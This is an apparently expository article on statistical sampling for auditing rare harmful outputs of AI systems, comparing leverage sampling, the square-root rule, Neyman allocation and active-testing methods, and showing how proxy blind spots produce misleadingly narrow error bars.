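The general bound depends on the number of features, d, times the squared residual, so adding a second feature improves the bound only if it cuts the squared residual by more than half. The flag cuts it by only 9%, from 1,098 to 999, despite catching 91% of the harmful outputs. Most flagged outputs are harmless, and a linear fit that assigns all of them 0.1 is still wrong by 0.9 on each of the thousand that are harmful. To bring the general bound down to 20% with 5,000 labels and two features, the features would have to explain about 89% of the variation in the labels. With this flag, reaching a bound of 20%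 would take about 41,000 labels, although about 4,400 would give a standard error of 20%.

### Leverage does not depend on which group is harmful

Suppose the proxy were badly wrong, so that the 10,000 flagged outputs included only 99 harmful ones and the other 990,000 included 1,000. The features would be the same, so the leverage scores and draw probabilities would be too. Half of the labels would still go to the flagged group, but most of the harmful outputs would be in the other group, which the audit samples thinly.

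| Pool | Standard error, uniform audit | Standard error, leverage sampling | General bound for leverage sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As in the example | 43% | 19% | 58% |
| Harmful counts swapped | 43% | 57% | 60% |

The bound is nearly tight for the swapped pool, which explains why it is so pessimistic for the original one. The theorem gives the same kind of guarantee for every possible set of labels, including sets for which the proxy is misleading, so a guarantee of that kind can't be tighter just because the proxy happens to be right.

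Leverage sampling helped in the original pool because the harm was concentrated in a small group, and members of small groups have higher leverage. The draw probabilities would have been the same if the feature had marked 10,000 outputs containing a table, or 10,000 in Welsh. Reversing the coding, so that 1 means "not flagged", would not change them either.

Both harm scores and leverage scores can be turned into draw probabilities, but a harm score is a guess about an output's label, while a leverage score measures how unusual the output's features are. A leverage score can be exactly right and still give no information about harm. An auditor who replaces leverage scores with harm scores can no longer rely on the theorem, because its proof requires that no row's draw probability be far below its share of the leverage, and harm scores don't guarantee this.

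The lower bound does not fully apply here either. Chen and Price proved that about d/ε labels are necessary in the worst case, but the noise in their hard case is unrelated to anything the analyst knows beforehand. A good proxy gives the analyst information about which labels are 1, so the bound does not rule out beating the uniform rate, as in the gain from 43% to 19%.

### A condition that does carry over

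One part of the theory transfers well if we apply it directly to the sum of the labels, T. The ideal draw probabilities for estimating T are 1/T for every harmful output and zero for every harmless one. An auditor can't set these without knowing the labels, but we can ask how much accuracy is lost by using other probabilities.

Suppose that every harmful output has a draw probability of at least β/T, for some β between 0 and 1. Then 1/q is at most T/β for each of the T harmful outputs, and the sum of y²/q over the pool is at most T²/β. Substituting this into the variance formula gives

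Var(T̂) / T² ≤ (1/β − 1) / n

This is the counterpart of the condition on approximate leverage scores. The 2017 lectures state it for a more general problem, estimating the product of two matrices from a sample of matching columns and rows. The number of harmful outputs is one such product, a row of N ones times a column of N labels. The lectures give the bound as 1/(βn), and the −1 comes from the exact variance in *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016).

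The lectures also consider draw probabilities that depend on only one of the two matrices. An auditor knows the row of ones but not the column of labels. Probabilities based on the ones alone are uniform, so the bound on the relative variance is again 1/(np). Improving on that bound requires information about the labels.

For the example pool, the condition gives the following label requirements for a standard error of at most 20%:

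| β | Lowest draw probability of a harmful output, relative to a uniform audit | Labels that guarantee a 20% standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 455 times | 25 |
| 0.1 | 91 times | 225 |
| 0.01 | 9.1 times | 2,475 |
| 0.0011 (uniform audit) | the same | 22,700 |
| 0.00056 (leverage sampling with the flag) | about half | 45,000 |

According to the 2016 notes, these results are robust. If the probabilities are off by a factor of two, roughly twice as many samples will make up for it. That is reasonable for matrix problems, where an analyst can often compute the ideal probabilities or something close to them. An auditor of rare harm may be off by a factor of several hundred. Being off by only a factor of two (β = 0.5) would mean that at least half of all draws landed on harmful outputs, and that every harmful output had at least half its ideal probability of being drawn.

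With 5,000 labels, a guarantee of 20% requires a β of about 0.005, so every harmful output needs at least 4.5 times its uniform draw probability. Since the probabilities sum to 1, at most about 221,000 outputs can meet that requirement. The proxy would have to identify the other 779,000, 78% of the pool, with no harmful outputs among them. The flag in the example falls far short of this, because the 99 harmful outputs it misses could be anywhere among the 990,000 unflagged ones.

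Like the general regression bound, this one is often pessimistic. It treats every harmful output as if it had the lowest draw probability of any of them. The exact relative variance uses an average instead:

Var(T̂) / T² = (A − 1) / n, where A is the average of 1/(Tq) over the harmful outputs

Under leverage sampling with the flag, 1/(Tq) is about 18 for a flagged harmful output and about 1,800 for an unflagged one. The average over all harmful outputs is 179, which gives the standard error of 19% found above. Unflagged outputs are 9% of the harmful ones but contribute 91% of the sum. So harmful outputs with low draw probabilities can be tolerable if there are few enough of them and their probabilities are not too low.

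In a regression, the analyst can compare each row's leverage score with its draw probability before buying any labels, and raise any probability that is too low. In an audit, β depends on the harmful outputs that the proxy rates lowest. Nobody knows in advance which outputs those are, and the audit is unlikely to reveal them because it seldom draws them. The auditor knows the lowest draw probability in the whole pool and, given a value for T, can calculate the worst case from it. Any stronger bound requires an assumption about the proxy's mistakes.

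### Using the proxy to choose among samples

One method in the regression literature does use guesses about the labels. *Quadrature Sampling of Parametric Models with Bi-fidelity Boosting* (Cheng, Malik and colleagues, 2022) considers simulations that take a lot of computation but have a rough version that takes little. The rough version supplies an approximate response for every row, much as a proxy supplies a score for every output. The method has four steps.

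1. Draw L candidate samples, for example by leverage score.
2. Fit a regression to the cheap responses in each sample.
3. Measure how well each fit matches the cheap responses over all N rows, and keep the sample with the smallest error.
4. Buy the expensive responses for that sample only, and fit the regression to them.

The cheap responses affect which sample the analyst uses, but they never replace the expensive ones in the final fit.

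The method works if samples that are good for the cheap responses are also good for the expensive ones. Cheng and colleagues measure this with a correlation, ν. They take the part of the cheap responses that the features cannot explain, do the same for the expensive responses, and calculate the absolute correlation between the two residuals. Let μ be the square root of a sample's excess squared error divided by the smallest possible squared error. With high probability,

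μ(chosen sample) ≤ μ(best of the L samples) + 2√(6(1 − ν)ε)

If ν is 1, the method does as well as choosing with full knowledge of the expensive responses. The analysis suggests that extra candidates are worthwhile only up to about L = 1/(1 − ν), because beyond that the mismatch between the cheap and expensive responses dominates.

The test case was a fluid heated from one side, with a simulation on a 128 × 128 grid as the expensive model and one on a 16 × 16 grid as the cheap model. With ten candidate samples and 1,000 runs per setting, the method reduced the error in every setting. The reduction was larger with the set of features for which a sample's squared errors on the cheap and expensive responses were more strongly correlated. The correlation was at least 0.98 with that set and between 0.18 and 0.66 with the other.

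In an audit with a constant as the only feature, ν is the ordinary correlation between the proxy and the labels. For the flag in the example pool, ν is 0.30, so 1/(1 − ν) is about 1.4 and there is little reason to draw even a second candidate. The method would choose the uniform sample whose share of flagged outputs is closest to the pool's 1%, but even a perfect match would only reduce the standard error from 43% to 41%. To justify ten candidates, ν would have to be 0.9, meaning the proxy explained 81% of the variation in the labels instead of 9%.

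Adding the flag to the features does not help, because the fit then matches the flag exactly and leaves no residuals to compare. A graded score would leave residuals, but it would need to distinguish harmful from harmless outputs within the flagged and unflagged groups. Choosing a sample by its fit also changes each output's chance of being selected, so the estimate may no longer be exactly unbiased with the original importance weights.

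The method draws candidate samples uniformly and uses the proxy only to pick one of them. This helps an auditor who doubts the proxy, because a bad proxy can't make whole groups of outputs impossible to sample. But it also means that even a good proxy can't greatly increase the number of harmful outputs in the sample.

### Subsampling rare events when the labels are known

Statisticians have also studied subsampling for data in which one label is rare, usually with logistic regression, which models the probability that a label is 1. These papers assume that someone already has all the labels and wants to save computing time, so their purpose differs from that of an audit, even though they sound closer to auditing than anything in the least-squares literature.

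Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local Case-Control Sampling*, use a rough pilot model to predict the probability p̃ that each label y is 1. They keep each data point with probability |y − p̃|, so the sample consists mostly of points whose labels the pilot predicted poorly. If the model being fitted is correct, and the pilot is accurate and independent of the data, then in large samples the variance of the fitted coefficients is exactly twice what the full data would give.

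With the two group rates as the pilot, the rule would keep about 2,000 of the million outputs in the example pool, half of them harmful. It would keep an unflagged harmful output with probability 0.9999 and an unflagged harmless one with probability 0.0001. An auditor can't apply the rule without knowing y. A proxy-weighted audit is most likely to miss the harmful outputs with low scores, which this rule almost always keeps.

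*Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (HaiYing Wang, 2020) shows that as the data grow and the event becomes rarer, the error in the coefficients shrinks with the square root of the number of 1s, not of the total number of rows. In a pool like the example, a million labels would therefore give errors on the order of 1/√1,099, or 3%. Wang also proved that discarding most of the 0s does not increase this error in the limit, as long as the remaining 0s still greatly outnumber the 1s.

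The sampling plan keeps every observation whose response is 1, because Wang's introduction warns that "sampling will not work without looking at responses" and would probably miss the rare cases. The theory also assumes that features change the risk by a limited factor while the baseline risk falls toward zero. In Wang's example, phoning while driving makes an accident more likely, but accidents remain rare even among drivers who phone, whereas auditors hope for a proxy that predicts harm more strongly.

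The result about information agrees with the uniform audit, whose relative error is about one over the square root of the expected number of harmful outputs in the sample. The same rule does not apply to a tilted sample. Leverage sampling with the flag finds about 250 harmful outputs, so the rule would give an error of 6%, but the actual standard error is 19%. Nearly all of those 250 come from the flagged group and provide almost no information about the unflagged one.

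In the later paper *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data*, Wang, Zhang and Wang (2021) keep all the 1s and favor 0s that resemble them. They applied this method to more than 300 billion records of whether users clicked on an item. They warn that weighting rows by the inverse of their sampling probabilities can make an estimate unstable, because a single row with a very small probability can dominate it. They instead build the sampling probabilities into the logistic model, which reduces the variance of the coefficients.

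For an audit, that remedy would make the count of harmful outputs depend on the model being right. Fithian and Hastie use an invented example to show how an older correction of this kind, which samples equal numbers of 1s and 0s and then adjusts the model, can fail. In the example, eating oatmeal raises the risk of a disease for people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else, but the model allows only one effect for both groups. The estimated effect of eating oatmeal is to multiply the odds of disease by about 4 when the model is fitted to the whole population, but by 0.44 when it is fitted to the balanced sample and then corrected.

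*Scale-invariant Optimal Sampling for Rare-events Data with Sparse Models* shows that the earlier "optimal" probabilities for sampling the 0s also depend on the units of the features. In a simulation, changing the scale of one feature made them perform about as badly as uniform sampling. Leverage scores don't have this defect, since changing a feature's units doesn't change the set of possible fitted vectors. The scale-invariant method avoids the defect by minimizing prediction error, but like the earlier methods it keeps every 1 and samples only the 0s, so it needs the labels first. An auditor with an archive of labeled outputs could use these methods to train a proxy with less computation, but not to decide which unlabeled outputs to examine.

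## Which sampling probabilities would be best if the proxy were accurate?

If the proxy were accurate, the most precise audit would sample each output with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being harmful. Sampling in proportion to the chance itself would be no more precise than sampling uniformly.

Let r be an output's chance of being harmful given its score. A score is *calibrated* if, among outputs scored r, a fraction r are harmful. In the example pool, r is 0.1 for flagged outputs and 0.0001 for unflagged ones. Suppose for now that the auditor knows these rates.

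### The square-root rule

The draw probabilities q affect the variance only through the sum of y²/q over the pool, which equals Σ y/q when labels are 0 or 1. The auditor doesn't know the labels in advance but can use the scores to calculate the expected value of this sum, Σ r/q, where r is the probability that y = 1. The best draw probabilities minimize this expected value while summing to 1.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that (Σ ab)² is at most Σ a² × Σ b² for any two lists of numbers a and b. Taking a = √(r/q) and b = √q gives

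(Σ √r)² ≤ (Σ r/q) × (Σ q) = Σ r/q

Sampling probabilities q proportional to √r minimize Σ r/q, giving a value of (Σ √r)².

In the example pool, √r is about 0.316 for a flagged output and 0.01 for an unflagged one. A flagged output is a thousand times as likely to be harmful, but the auditor should make it only about 32 times as likely to be drawn. The square roots sum to about 3,162 over the flagged group and 9,900 over the unflagged group, or 13,062 in all, so

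Var(T̂) = (1/5,000) × (13,062² − 1,099²) ≈ 33,900

The standard error is 184, or 17% of the true total, compared with 43% for the uniform audit. A uniform audit would need about 32,400 labels to reach 17%.

### Why proportional sampling gains nothing

Now suppose the auditor makes q proportional to r. If R is the sum of r over the pool, then q = r/R, so r/q equals R for every output and sums to N × R over N outputs. In a uniform audit, q = 1/N, so r/q = N × r, which also sums to N × R. The two audits therefore have the same expected variance, however well the scores separate harmful outputs from harmless ones.

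The only exception is outputs that are certain to be harmless. Proportional sampling never draws an output with r = 0, so those outputs drop out of the sum. But the auditor could get the same benefit by removing them from the pool and sampling the rest uniformly.

Both audits belong to a family in which q is proportional to r raised to some power a. For this family,

Σ r/q = (Σ r^(1−a)) × (Σ r^a)

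Replacing a with 1 − a swaps the two factors and leaves the product unchanged, so the uniform audit (a = 0) and the proportional audit (a = 1) give the same product. The square-root rule is the midpoint, a = 1/2.

| Exponent a | Share of draws from the unflagged group | Average number of draws that are harmful, out of 5,000 | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (uniform) | 99% | 5.5 | 43% |
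| 0.25 | 95% | 27 | 22% |
| 0.5 (square root) | 76% | 121 | 17% |
| 0.75 | 36% | 321 | 22% |
| 1 (proportional) | 9% | 455 | 43% |

The proportional audit finds 83 times as many harmful outputs as the uniform one but is no more precise, though its errors have a different pattern. A harmful output found in the flagged group has an importance weight of about 2.2, while one found in the unflagged group has a weight of about 2,200. In about 96% of proportional audits, the auditor finds no harmful outputs in the unflagged group, and the estimate is close to 1,000, which is 9% too low. In most of the rest, the auditor finds one, and the estimate is around 3,200. The usual result is closer to the truth than a typical uniform estimate, but the auditor would get much the same result if the unflagged group contained no harmful outputs.

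### Why most of the draws go to unflagged outputs

The square-root rule allocates about 76% of the budget to outputs that the proxy did not flag, because there are 99 times as many of them as flagged outputs. Each unflagged output is still 23% less likely to be drawn than in a uniform audit.

We can also see why the rule is best by moving a little draw probability from one output to another. Raising an output's q slightly reduces its term r/q at a rate of r/q², so moving probability toward the output with the higher rate lowers the variance. In a uniform audit, the rate is 1,000 times as high for flagged outputs, so the auditor should draw them more often. In a proportional audit, it is 1,000 times as high for unflagged outputs, so the auditor is drawing flagged outputs too often. The rates are equal when q is proportional to √r, and no further move lowers the variance.

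The general rule is to make q proportional to the square root of the average of y², given what the sampler knows. The older survey rule of sampling in proportion to size worked well for the three wheat farms because a farm's harvest is roughly predictable from its size, so the square root of its average square is close to its average. For a label that is 1 with probability r, the average and the average square are both r, and the square root of r is much larger than r when r is small. The two rules therefore agree only when r is 0 or 1, which means the label is already certain.

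The auditor needs only a rough estimate of the rates. If the auditor believed that flagged outputs were 100 or 10,000 times as likely to be harmful as unflagged ones, when the true ratio was 1,000, the standard error would rise only from 17% to 19%. The even split that leverage sampling produced also gave 19%. Such errors matter much less than a proxy that misses a whole type of harm.

### A sample meant to find harm

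The square-root rule is a poor way to find harmful outputs. In the example pool, it gives about 121 harmful draws, whereas auditing only flagged outputs finds about 500 harmful outputs.

The square root does appear in one kind of search. Press's *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* considers security checks that select people at random, without tracking who has already been checked. Exactly one person is the target, and pᵢ is the probability that it is person i. If each check selects person i with probability qᵢ, the average number of checks needed to find the target is Σ pᵢ/qᵢ. This is the same sum as in the audit, so the same square-root rule minimizes it. Checking people in proportion to their risk takes as long on average as checking everyone with equal probability. Press explains that proportional checking wastes effort by repeatedly selecting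 the same innocent high-risk people.

A searcher with a list can avoid the repeats. Suppose that the example pool contained a single harmful output, with a 91% chance of being in the flagged group. Its average cost of discovery would be:

| Search method | Average number of outputs examined |
| --- | --- |
| Random draws, uniform | 1,000,000 |
| Random draws, proportional to risk | 1,000,000 |
| Random draws, square root of risk | 155,000 |
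| Each output once, flagged ones first | 50,000 |

Going down the list is not always the best search either, if harmful outputs come in clusters. Garnett and colleagues give an example with three items, of which only two can be labelled. Two of the items always share the same label and are both targets with probability ε, while the third is independent and is a target with a higher probability, δ. If ε is 0.3 and δ is 0.4, starting with the third item finds 0.7 targets on average. Starting with one of the pair finds 0.88, because if it is a target then the other is too, and if it isn't, the second label can go to the third item. They also prove that a search that plans further ahead can beat one that plans less far ahead by any factor, given a suitable arrangement of clusters. An auditor looking for harmful outputs with a common cause could use this by checking similar outputs after each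 find.

### Neyman allocation across score groups

An auditor can divide the pool into *score groups* and fix the number of labels for each, instead of giving every output its own draw probability. The auditor then samples uniformly within each group. To estimate the total number of harmful outputs, the auditor multiplies each group's size by the share of its sampled outputs that are harmful, then adds the results.

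Suppose that group h has N_h outputs, a harm rate of r_h and n_h labels. The variance of the estimate is

Var(T̂) = Σ N_h² × r_h(1 − r_h) / n_h, summed over groups

By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument, the best n_h is proportional to N_h × √(r_h(1 − r_h)), which is the group's size times the standard deviation of its labels. This is called *Neyman allocation*. When harm is rare in every group, 1 − r_h is close to 1, so the rule is nearly identical to the square-root rule.

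Neyman allocation and the square-root rule differ for groups that are almost entirely harmful. If 99% of a group is harmful, Neyman allocation gives each of its outputs about a tenth as much of the budget as the square-root rule would, relative to rare-harm groups. A few labels are enough to confirm that nearly all of the group is harmful, and the estimator then applies that rate to the whole group. The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator doesn't use groups, so its estimate varies with how many draws happen to land on these outputs.

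For the example pool, Neyman allocation assigns about 1,163 labels to the flagged group and 3,837 to the unflagged group. The standard error is 16.6%, compared with 16.7% for the square-root rule with independent draws. The two are close because grouping only removes the random variation in how many draws land in each group, which added little error here. The allocation matters much more. If the auditor kept the same two groups but assigned labels in proportion to group size, only 50 would go to flagged outputs and the standard error would be 41%.

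### An early test on simulated agents

Uesato and colleagues applied the square-root rule to AI agents in 2018. They tested the humanoid and an agent driving a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall. Each test started from a random condition, which was a standing pose for the humanoid or a track shape for the car. The same condition could lead to success or failure because of other randomness in the run, so each condition had a failure probability, f. The researchers proved that the variance is lowest when the tester multiplies each condition's usual sampling probability by √f. They also pointed out that if the starting condition fully determined the outcome, the multiplier would be the outcome itself.

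In their sampling method, the tester draws a starting condition in the usual way, keeps it with probability f^a, and repeats until one is kept. After running the agent, the tester weights any failure in proportion to 1/f^a. The constant of proportionality can be determined from many draws, which take little compute. The theory suggests setting a to 0.5, but they left it adjustable because the predicted f is never exact. They suggested that a larger a may work better if the predictor overestimates failure, and a smaller a if it underestimates failure.

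Training the predictor was the hard part because the humanoid fell so rarely that collecting enough falls to learn from would have taken longer than training the agent, which took about 300,000 episodes. The researchers instead used failures from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker, and from versions with random noise added to their actions. The predictor took the stage of training as an input, and for the humanoid also the amount of noise. This approach relied on the weaker agents failing in similar situations to the final one. The predictor could still get the overall failure rate wrong, since multiplying every f by the same constant leaves the sampling probabilities unchanged. An auditor could similarly train a proxy on the outputs of an older, less safe model, assuming it fails in similar situations to the model being audited.

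For failure search, the method drew 1,000 starting conditions for the car or 10,000 for the humanoid, ran only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. For risk estimation, the researchers counted how many episodes each method needed for its estimate to be within a factor of three of the true failure rate in 95% of repeated evaluations. They estimated the true rates from 5 million random episodes for the car and 20 million for the humanoid.

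| Task | Episodes with random testing | Episodes with the predictor | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find one failure, car | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the failure rate, car | 11,000 | 750 | about 15 times |
| Estimate the failure rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

(The search figures are medians over five agents, which is why the reductions do not exactly match the ratios of the episode counts.)

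The same kind of predictor helped far more with finding failures than with estimating how often they occur. A search can concentrate on the starting conditions that the predictor rates as most dangerous. Choosing from ten times as many starting conditions made the search 1.7 times faster for the car and 2.4 times faster for the humanoid. An estimate has to cover every kind of failure, including those with lower predicted risk. Uesato and colleagues take their good estimates as evidence that the predictor did not badly undersample any important kind of failure, because undersampling would have produced large weights and erratic estimates.

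The savings in time were smaller than the savings in episodes because the predictor needed training. Finding a humanoid failure took about 77 hours with random testing and 6 minutes with the predictor, but training the predictor took 70 minutes, so the overall speedup was 61-fold. Training time matters less in an audit, where human labels are usually the main cost.

### Using the score as a prediction too

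So far the proxy has only decided which outputs to label. It can also supply a first guess at the total, which the labels then correct. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, developed this approach for any machine learning model that predicts labels. If f is now the prediction for an output, the estimate of the total, written for n independent draws, is

T̂ = Σ f + (1/n) × Σ (y − f)/q

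The first sum is over the whole pool and the second is over the draws. The second term estimates the total error of the predictions, Σ (y − f), without bias, so the whole estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor. Better predictions reduce the variance because the errors to estimate are smaller. The method extends to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, and it can update the model as labels arrive.

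The best probability of drawing an output is proportional to the square root of the average of (y − f)², given what the auditor knows about that output, where y is the true label and f is the prediction. These probabilities favor outputs where the prediction is likely to be most wrong, which may not be the ones most likely to be harmful. An output with a 99% chance of being harmful needs little checking if the prediction is 0.99.

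For rare harm, though, this changes the best probabilities very little. If the prediction is the calibrated chance r, the error is 1 − r with probability r and −r otherwise, so its average square is r(1 − r). The best q is therefore proportional to √(r(1 − r)), as in Neyman allocation. In the example pool, √(r(1 − r)) is 0.300 instead of 0.316 for a flagged output, and still almost exactly 0.01 for an unflagged one. The share of draws from the unflagged group rises from 76% to 77%, and the standard error falls from 16.7% to 16.6%.

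Without better sampling, the predictions barely help, because the flag explains little of the variation in the labels. Adding calibrated predictions to a uniform sample reduces the standard error only from 43% to 41%.

Zrnic and Candès found the opposite pattern in data where the outcomes were common. They used a survey taken after the 2020 US election to estimate the share of people who approved of Joe Biden's messaging. For the same precision, their method needed over 85% fewer labels than a uniform sample without predictions, but only about 25% fewer than a uniform sample with predictions. Most of the saving came from the predictions. When they estimated the relationship between age and income in census data, choosing which records to label saved over 60% even compared with a uniform sample that used predictions.

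Their default settings would not suit rare harm. For yes-or-no labels, the default prediction is the more likely answer, and the draw probability is proportional to the smaller of r and 1 − r. If every output is more likely to be harmless than harmful, every prediction is 0 and the draw probability is proportional to r. This is the proportional rule, which is no better than a uniform audit. Using r instead of its square root loses little when chances range from 0.1 to 0.5, but it removes the whole benefit when they differ by a factor of 1,000. The full procedure also includes some uniform sampling, which recovers much of this loss.

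Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference*, extend the theory to statistics that compare pairs of items, such as the chance that a randomly chosen harmful output has a higher proxy score than a randomly chosen harmless one, a standard measure of how well a proxy ranks outputs. The best probabilities then depend on how much an item's label could change its comparisons with all the others. They train a model to predict the average size of this change and use that in place of the square root of its average square. The two are often similar for common outcomes. For a rare yes-or-no label with a prediction of 0, the first is r and the second is √r, so an auditor who used this shortcut to estimate prevalence would again get the proportional rule.

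### Active testing of language models

*Active testing* means choosing which test questions to label when measuring a model's performance. A second model, the *surrogate*, acts as the proxy by predicting where the model under test is likely to do badly.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the computation enough to make active testing practical for large models. They built the surrogate by giving a language model a few labeled examples in its prompt, with no further training. They sampled questions more often when the surrogate and the tested model disagreed, then used importance weights to correct for the uneven sampling. In their main experiments on four text-classification tasks, the method reduced the squared error of the estimated performance by a median of 32% compared with uniform sampling. A surrogate with 7 billion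 parameters worked well even for testing a model ten times its size. Using the surrogate's own guesses in place of labels was usually much worse.

None of these tasks involved rare harm. The rarest class for which the paper gives a figure was hate speech, at 11% of one dataset. The researchers also measured performance by log loss, a penalty that depends on how much probability the model gave to the correct answer, so nearly every question added something to the total. They describe the ideal draw probability as proportional to the expected loss. That is right if the question largely determines the loss, but if the loss is uncertain, the Cauchy–Schwarz argument gives a probability proportional to the square root of the expected squared loss. For a rare 0-or-1 label, sampling in proportion to the expected loss would be no better than sampling uniformly.

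Importance weights did less well on models that write out their answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adapted the earlier method to such models and found that it did not beat uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks. They attribute this to questions where the surrogate was confident but the tested model was not. The method rarely drew these questions, but when it did, their large weights dominated the estimate.

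They replaced the weights with score groups. The surrogate answers each question ten times, and the method sorts the questions into five groups by how much the meaning of the answers varies. It then allocates labels by approximate Neyman allocation, using the agreement among the surrogate's answers to estimate each group's standard deviation. With 70 labels, this reduced the squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling. It matched the precision of uniform sampling with 15% to 28% fewer labels, or 22.9% fewer on average.

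The benchmarks consisted of academic and visual questions, which models often get wrong, and Neyman allocation helps little when errors are common. A group with a 10% error rate has a standard deviation of 0.3, and one with a 50% error rate has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the best allocation is close to proportional to group size. In one experiment, knowing each group's true standard deviation would have reduced the squared error by only 17% on average, and the approximation reduced it by 16%. In the example pool, knowing the true standard deviations would reduce it by about 85%, because they differ by a factor of 30.

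An auditor of rare harm would also need to change Liu and colleagues' settings. They add 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation so that no group gets too few labels. Since the estimate cannot exceed 0.5, a question in the most uncertain group is at most 1.67 times as likely to be labeled as one in the most certain group. This setting worked well on their benchmarks, but in the example pool it would give the flagged group only about 69 of the 5,000 labels and leave a standard error of 35%.

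## What goes wrong when the proxy misses a kind of harm?

If the proxy gives one kind of harmful output the same low scores as harmless outputs, most audits will not draw an example of it. The estimate remains unbiased because the rare audit that does draw one gives it a huge importance weight, which offsets the underestimates from the audits that missed it. But nearly every audit underestimates the harm, with error bars that are far too narrow.

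### Four kinds of error in a score

If every score is wrong by the same factor, the sampling is unaffected, because the factor cancels out of the draw probabilities. The error matters only if the auditor also uses the scores as predictions and corrects them with the labels, as Zrnic and Candès do. In the example pool, predictions ten times too high would raise the standard error under the square-root rule from 17% to 26%.

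A distorted score ranks the outputs correctly but gets the ratios between them wrong. Suppose the proxy reports the square of each output's true chance of being harmful, so it gives one in 100 for flagged outputs and one in 100 million for unflagged ones. An auditor who applies the square-root rule to these scores samples in proportion to the true chances and does no better than a uniform audit. An auditor who samples in proportion to the scores does far worse. Checking how well the proxy ranks outputs would not reveal the distortion, because the order is right.

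Overconfidence can distort scores in this way. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, sampled texts for human labeling with probability proportional to one minus GPT-4o's stated confidence in its own label. One task was to estimate how many news headlines contained misinformation. GPT-4o was often overconfident, so some texts had very small sampling probabilities, and the resulting confidence intervals were often wide.

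Drift makes a proxy score less accurate because, as users and models change, some harmful outputs stop looking like the ones the proxy learned from. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 harmful outputs in the flagged group move to the unflagged group, while the auditor keeps the old draw probabilities. The standard error under the square-root rule rises from 17% to 36%, which removes most of the benefit over a uniform audit, whose standard error is 43%. Even if the flag became pure noise, the standard error would be 49%, not much worse than a uniform audit, because the rule gives each unflagged output a draw probability only 23% below the uniform one.

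A *blind spot* is a group of harmful outputs that the proxy scores as low as harmless ones. For example, the classifier might give low scores to harmful advice in a language it never saw in training. Recalibration can correct distorted scores, but it can't separate the outputs in a blind spot from harmless outputs with the same scores.

The table gives the standard error with 5,000 labels for each kind of error, as a share of the true total. The last row uses the pool described below.

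| Error in the score | Square-root rule | Proportional sampling | Uniform audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17% | 43% | 43% |
| Ten times too high everywhere | 17% | 43% | 43% |
| Squared, with the order preserved | 43% | 1,280% | 43% |
| Drift, with half the flagged harm now unflagged | 36% | 104% | 43% |
| Blind spot | 43% | 667% | 36% |

### An audit that misses a third of the harm

Suppose the flagged group still has 1,000 harmful outputs among 10,000, but the unflagged group has 500 harmful outputs instead of 99, so the true total is 1,500. The proxy correctly scores each flagged output at 0.1, but it scores each unflagged output at one in a million, which is about 500 times too low.

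Under proportional sampling, the unflagged group gets about 5 of the 5,000 draws. On average, 0.0025 draws land on the group's 500 harmful outputs, so 99.75% of audits find none of them. These audits estimate the total at about 1,000, with a 95% margin of error of about 83, which appears to rule out the true total.

In the other 0.25% of audits, a single find in the unflagged group adds about 200,000 to the estimate. Averaged over all audits, this adds 0.0025 × 200,000 = 500, the number that the other 99.75% miss. An auditor who saw an estimate of 201,000 might well discard the find as an outlier, but discarding such finds would make the method biased.

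The square-root rule is much safer. It gives the unflagged group about 1,190 draws, which contain 0.6 harmful outputs on average. The auditor still finds no harmful outputs in this group 55% of the time.

| Harmful outputs found in the unflagged group | Chance | Typical estimate | Reported 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 55% | 1,000 | ±97 |
| 1 | 33% | 1,830 | ±1,630 |
| 2 | 10% | 2,660 | ±2,300 |
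| 3 or more | 2% | 3,490 or more | ±2,820 or more |

More than half of these audits report a narrow interval that excludes the true value, and the reported margin of error is smallest when the auditor has missed the most harm.

The auditor is mainly trying to find out the true harm rate of the unflagged group, which is about one in 2,000. If the auditor already knew that rate, the square-root rule would assign most of the draws to that group, and the standard error would fall to 24%.

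### The detection limit

An auditor can calculate in advance how large a blind spot the audit could miss. For any set of harmful outputs, let Q be the sum of their draw probabilities. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, with Q in place of the prevalence, the audit will draw at least one output from the set with 95% probability only if nQ, the expected number of draws from the set, is at least 3.

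If k harmful outputs all have the draw probability q, the condition is

k ≥ 3 × 1/(nq)

so the detection limit is three times the importance weight of one such output. The auditor knows every importance weight before buying any labels, and the largest one in the pool shows where the audit is weakest.

| Audit with 5,000 draws | Fewest harmful unflagged outputs that it would detect with 95% probability |
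| --- | --- |
| Uniform | 600 |
| Square-root rule, unflagged outputs scored at 1 in 10,000 | 784 |
| Leverage sampling with the flag | 1,188 |
| Square-root rule, unflagged outputs scored at 1 in a million | 2,491 |
| Proportional, unflagged outputs scored at 1 in 10,000 | 6,594 |
| Proportional, unflagged outputs scored at 1 in a million | about 600,000 |

In the last case, more than 60% of the unflagged group would have to be harmful before the auditor could expect to notice. The auditor can lower the limit by drawing some of the 5,000 outputs uniformly, but no way of drawing them brings it below about 600 if the blind spot could be anywhere in the pool.

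Detecting a blind spot is also much easier than measuring it. With three expected finds, the estimated size of the set has a standard error of about 58%. Getting that down to 20% takes about 25 expected finds.

### How many draws does a reweighted estimate need?

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved a more general result about sample sizes using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how badly one probability distribution covers another. Here, each output has one probability under the distribution the auditor wants to learn about and another under the sampler. The divergence is the average logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, over outputs drawn from the first distribution. Under certain conditions, the number of draws required is roughly the exponential of the divergence. An estimate from far fewer draws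 is very likely to be too low, while one from far more is usually accurate.

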